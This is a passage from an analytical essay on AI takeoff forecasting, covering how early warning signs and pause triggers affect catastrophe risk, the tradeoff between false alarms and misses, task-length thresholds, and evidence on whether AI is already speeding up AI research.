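| When the sign appears | Distance covered when the pause starts | Time that would have been left at full speed | Chance of catastrophe |
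|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months before the Automated Coder | 0% | 18 months | 40% |
| 6 months before | 10% | 12 months | 43% |
| At the Automated Coder | 29% | 6 months | 52% |
| 3 months after | 49% | 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months after | 100% | None | 75% |

A sign that comes six months before the milestone instead of three months after it lowers the risk by 24 percentage points. Responding nine months faster would lower it by the same amount. A government willing to issue an emergency order could wait longer for evidence, but it would still need to recognise the sign, which took months in Anthropic's case.

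Gan assumes both the 18 months and the shape of the curve. If progress were steady, AI would have come two thirds of the way after a year, and officials would at least see how far it had come. An accelerating takeoff is harder to judge, because for most of it the end looks further away than it is.

### False alarms and misses

A sensitive trigger catches more real dangers but also goes off more often when there is none. Let q be the chance that the danger is near, h the chance that the trigger goes off if it is, and f the chance that it goes off if it isn't. With L as the loss from acting too late and E as the loss from acting too early, the expected loss is

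q × (1 − h) × L + (1 − q) × f × E

Suppose q is 20%, with L at 20 points of risk and E at 1 point, as before. A strict trigger that catches half of the real dangers and gives a false alarm in 5% of the cases where there is no danger has an expected loss of about 2 points. A sensitive trigger that catches 90% of the dangers but has a false alarm rate of 40% has an expected loss of about 0.7 points. The sensitive trigger is therefore better, even though almost two thirds of its alarms would be false.

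The strict trigger becomes the better one if a false alarm does enough damage (E above about 5.7 points), which could happen if people stopped listening to warnings after a few false alarms. This is a good reason to link the most sensitive trigger to something mild, such as extra audits, and to require stronger evidence for a pause.

The trigger also has to be set early enough to leave time to respond. In April, Kokotajlo thought the Automated Coder would arrive when AI could complete a task that takes a human a working year, or about 2,000 hours, with 80% reliability. If this task length doubles every 3.6 months and responding takes a year, it grows about tenfold during the response, so the trigger has to be at 200 hours. If measurements could also be 2.3 times too low, the trigger has to be at about 87 hours, or roughly two working weeks.

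On the benchmark estimate that Naam criticises, AI would reach 87 hours in about March 2027. Starting from OpenAI's 12 minutes on real work, AI would reach it in spring 2029 at the same rate of growth, and Naam finds that growth on real work has been slower. People who agreed on the number of hours could still disagree by two years or more about when to act. They would also have to agree in advance which tasks counted and who would measure them.

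### Whether crunch time has begun

The best evidence that crunch time has begun is that AI already seems to be speeding up the work of building better AI. Cotra considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, well ahead of the Hugging Face attack, and notes that a simple extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project tried several other extrapolations. One, based on Anthropic's records of how many research tasks it has automated, predicts a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Another, based on Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI helps them, predicts one in mid-2028. These methods share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

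Some researchers think the danger is already serious enough to change what companies should do. Geoffrey Irving, who works on AI safety, wrote in August that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier company, even if the others carried on. Most of his colleagues did not go that far. *The Pacing of the Frontier* also disagreed with him, though less confidently than two weeks earlier.

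There is also good evidence that crunch time has not begun. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Models are worst at the kind of judgement those decisions require, and METR's estimate of the speed-up falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. The speed-up might also level off. As the easier discoveries run out, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its present rate, and IFP thinks even full automation might only continue the existing trend.

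Whether the signs would come in time also depends on the planned response. A treaty that takes at least two and a half years to arrange could not start before the middle of 2029. Someone who trusts the AI Futures Project and Naam equally might put the chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028 at 26%, the average of 50% from the AI Futures Project and 2% from a sceptic like Naam. For a diplomat, that chance of being too late is high enough to make the decisions being made now the important ones. An official who only needs to order a short stop can still reasonably wait for better evidence.

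Some of that evidence should come soon. Extrapolating Anthropic's records suggests that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027. If people are still choosing the experiments then, the forecasts of November 2026 were probably too early. If they aren't, there may be only a few months left to respond.
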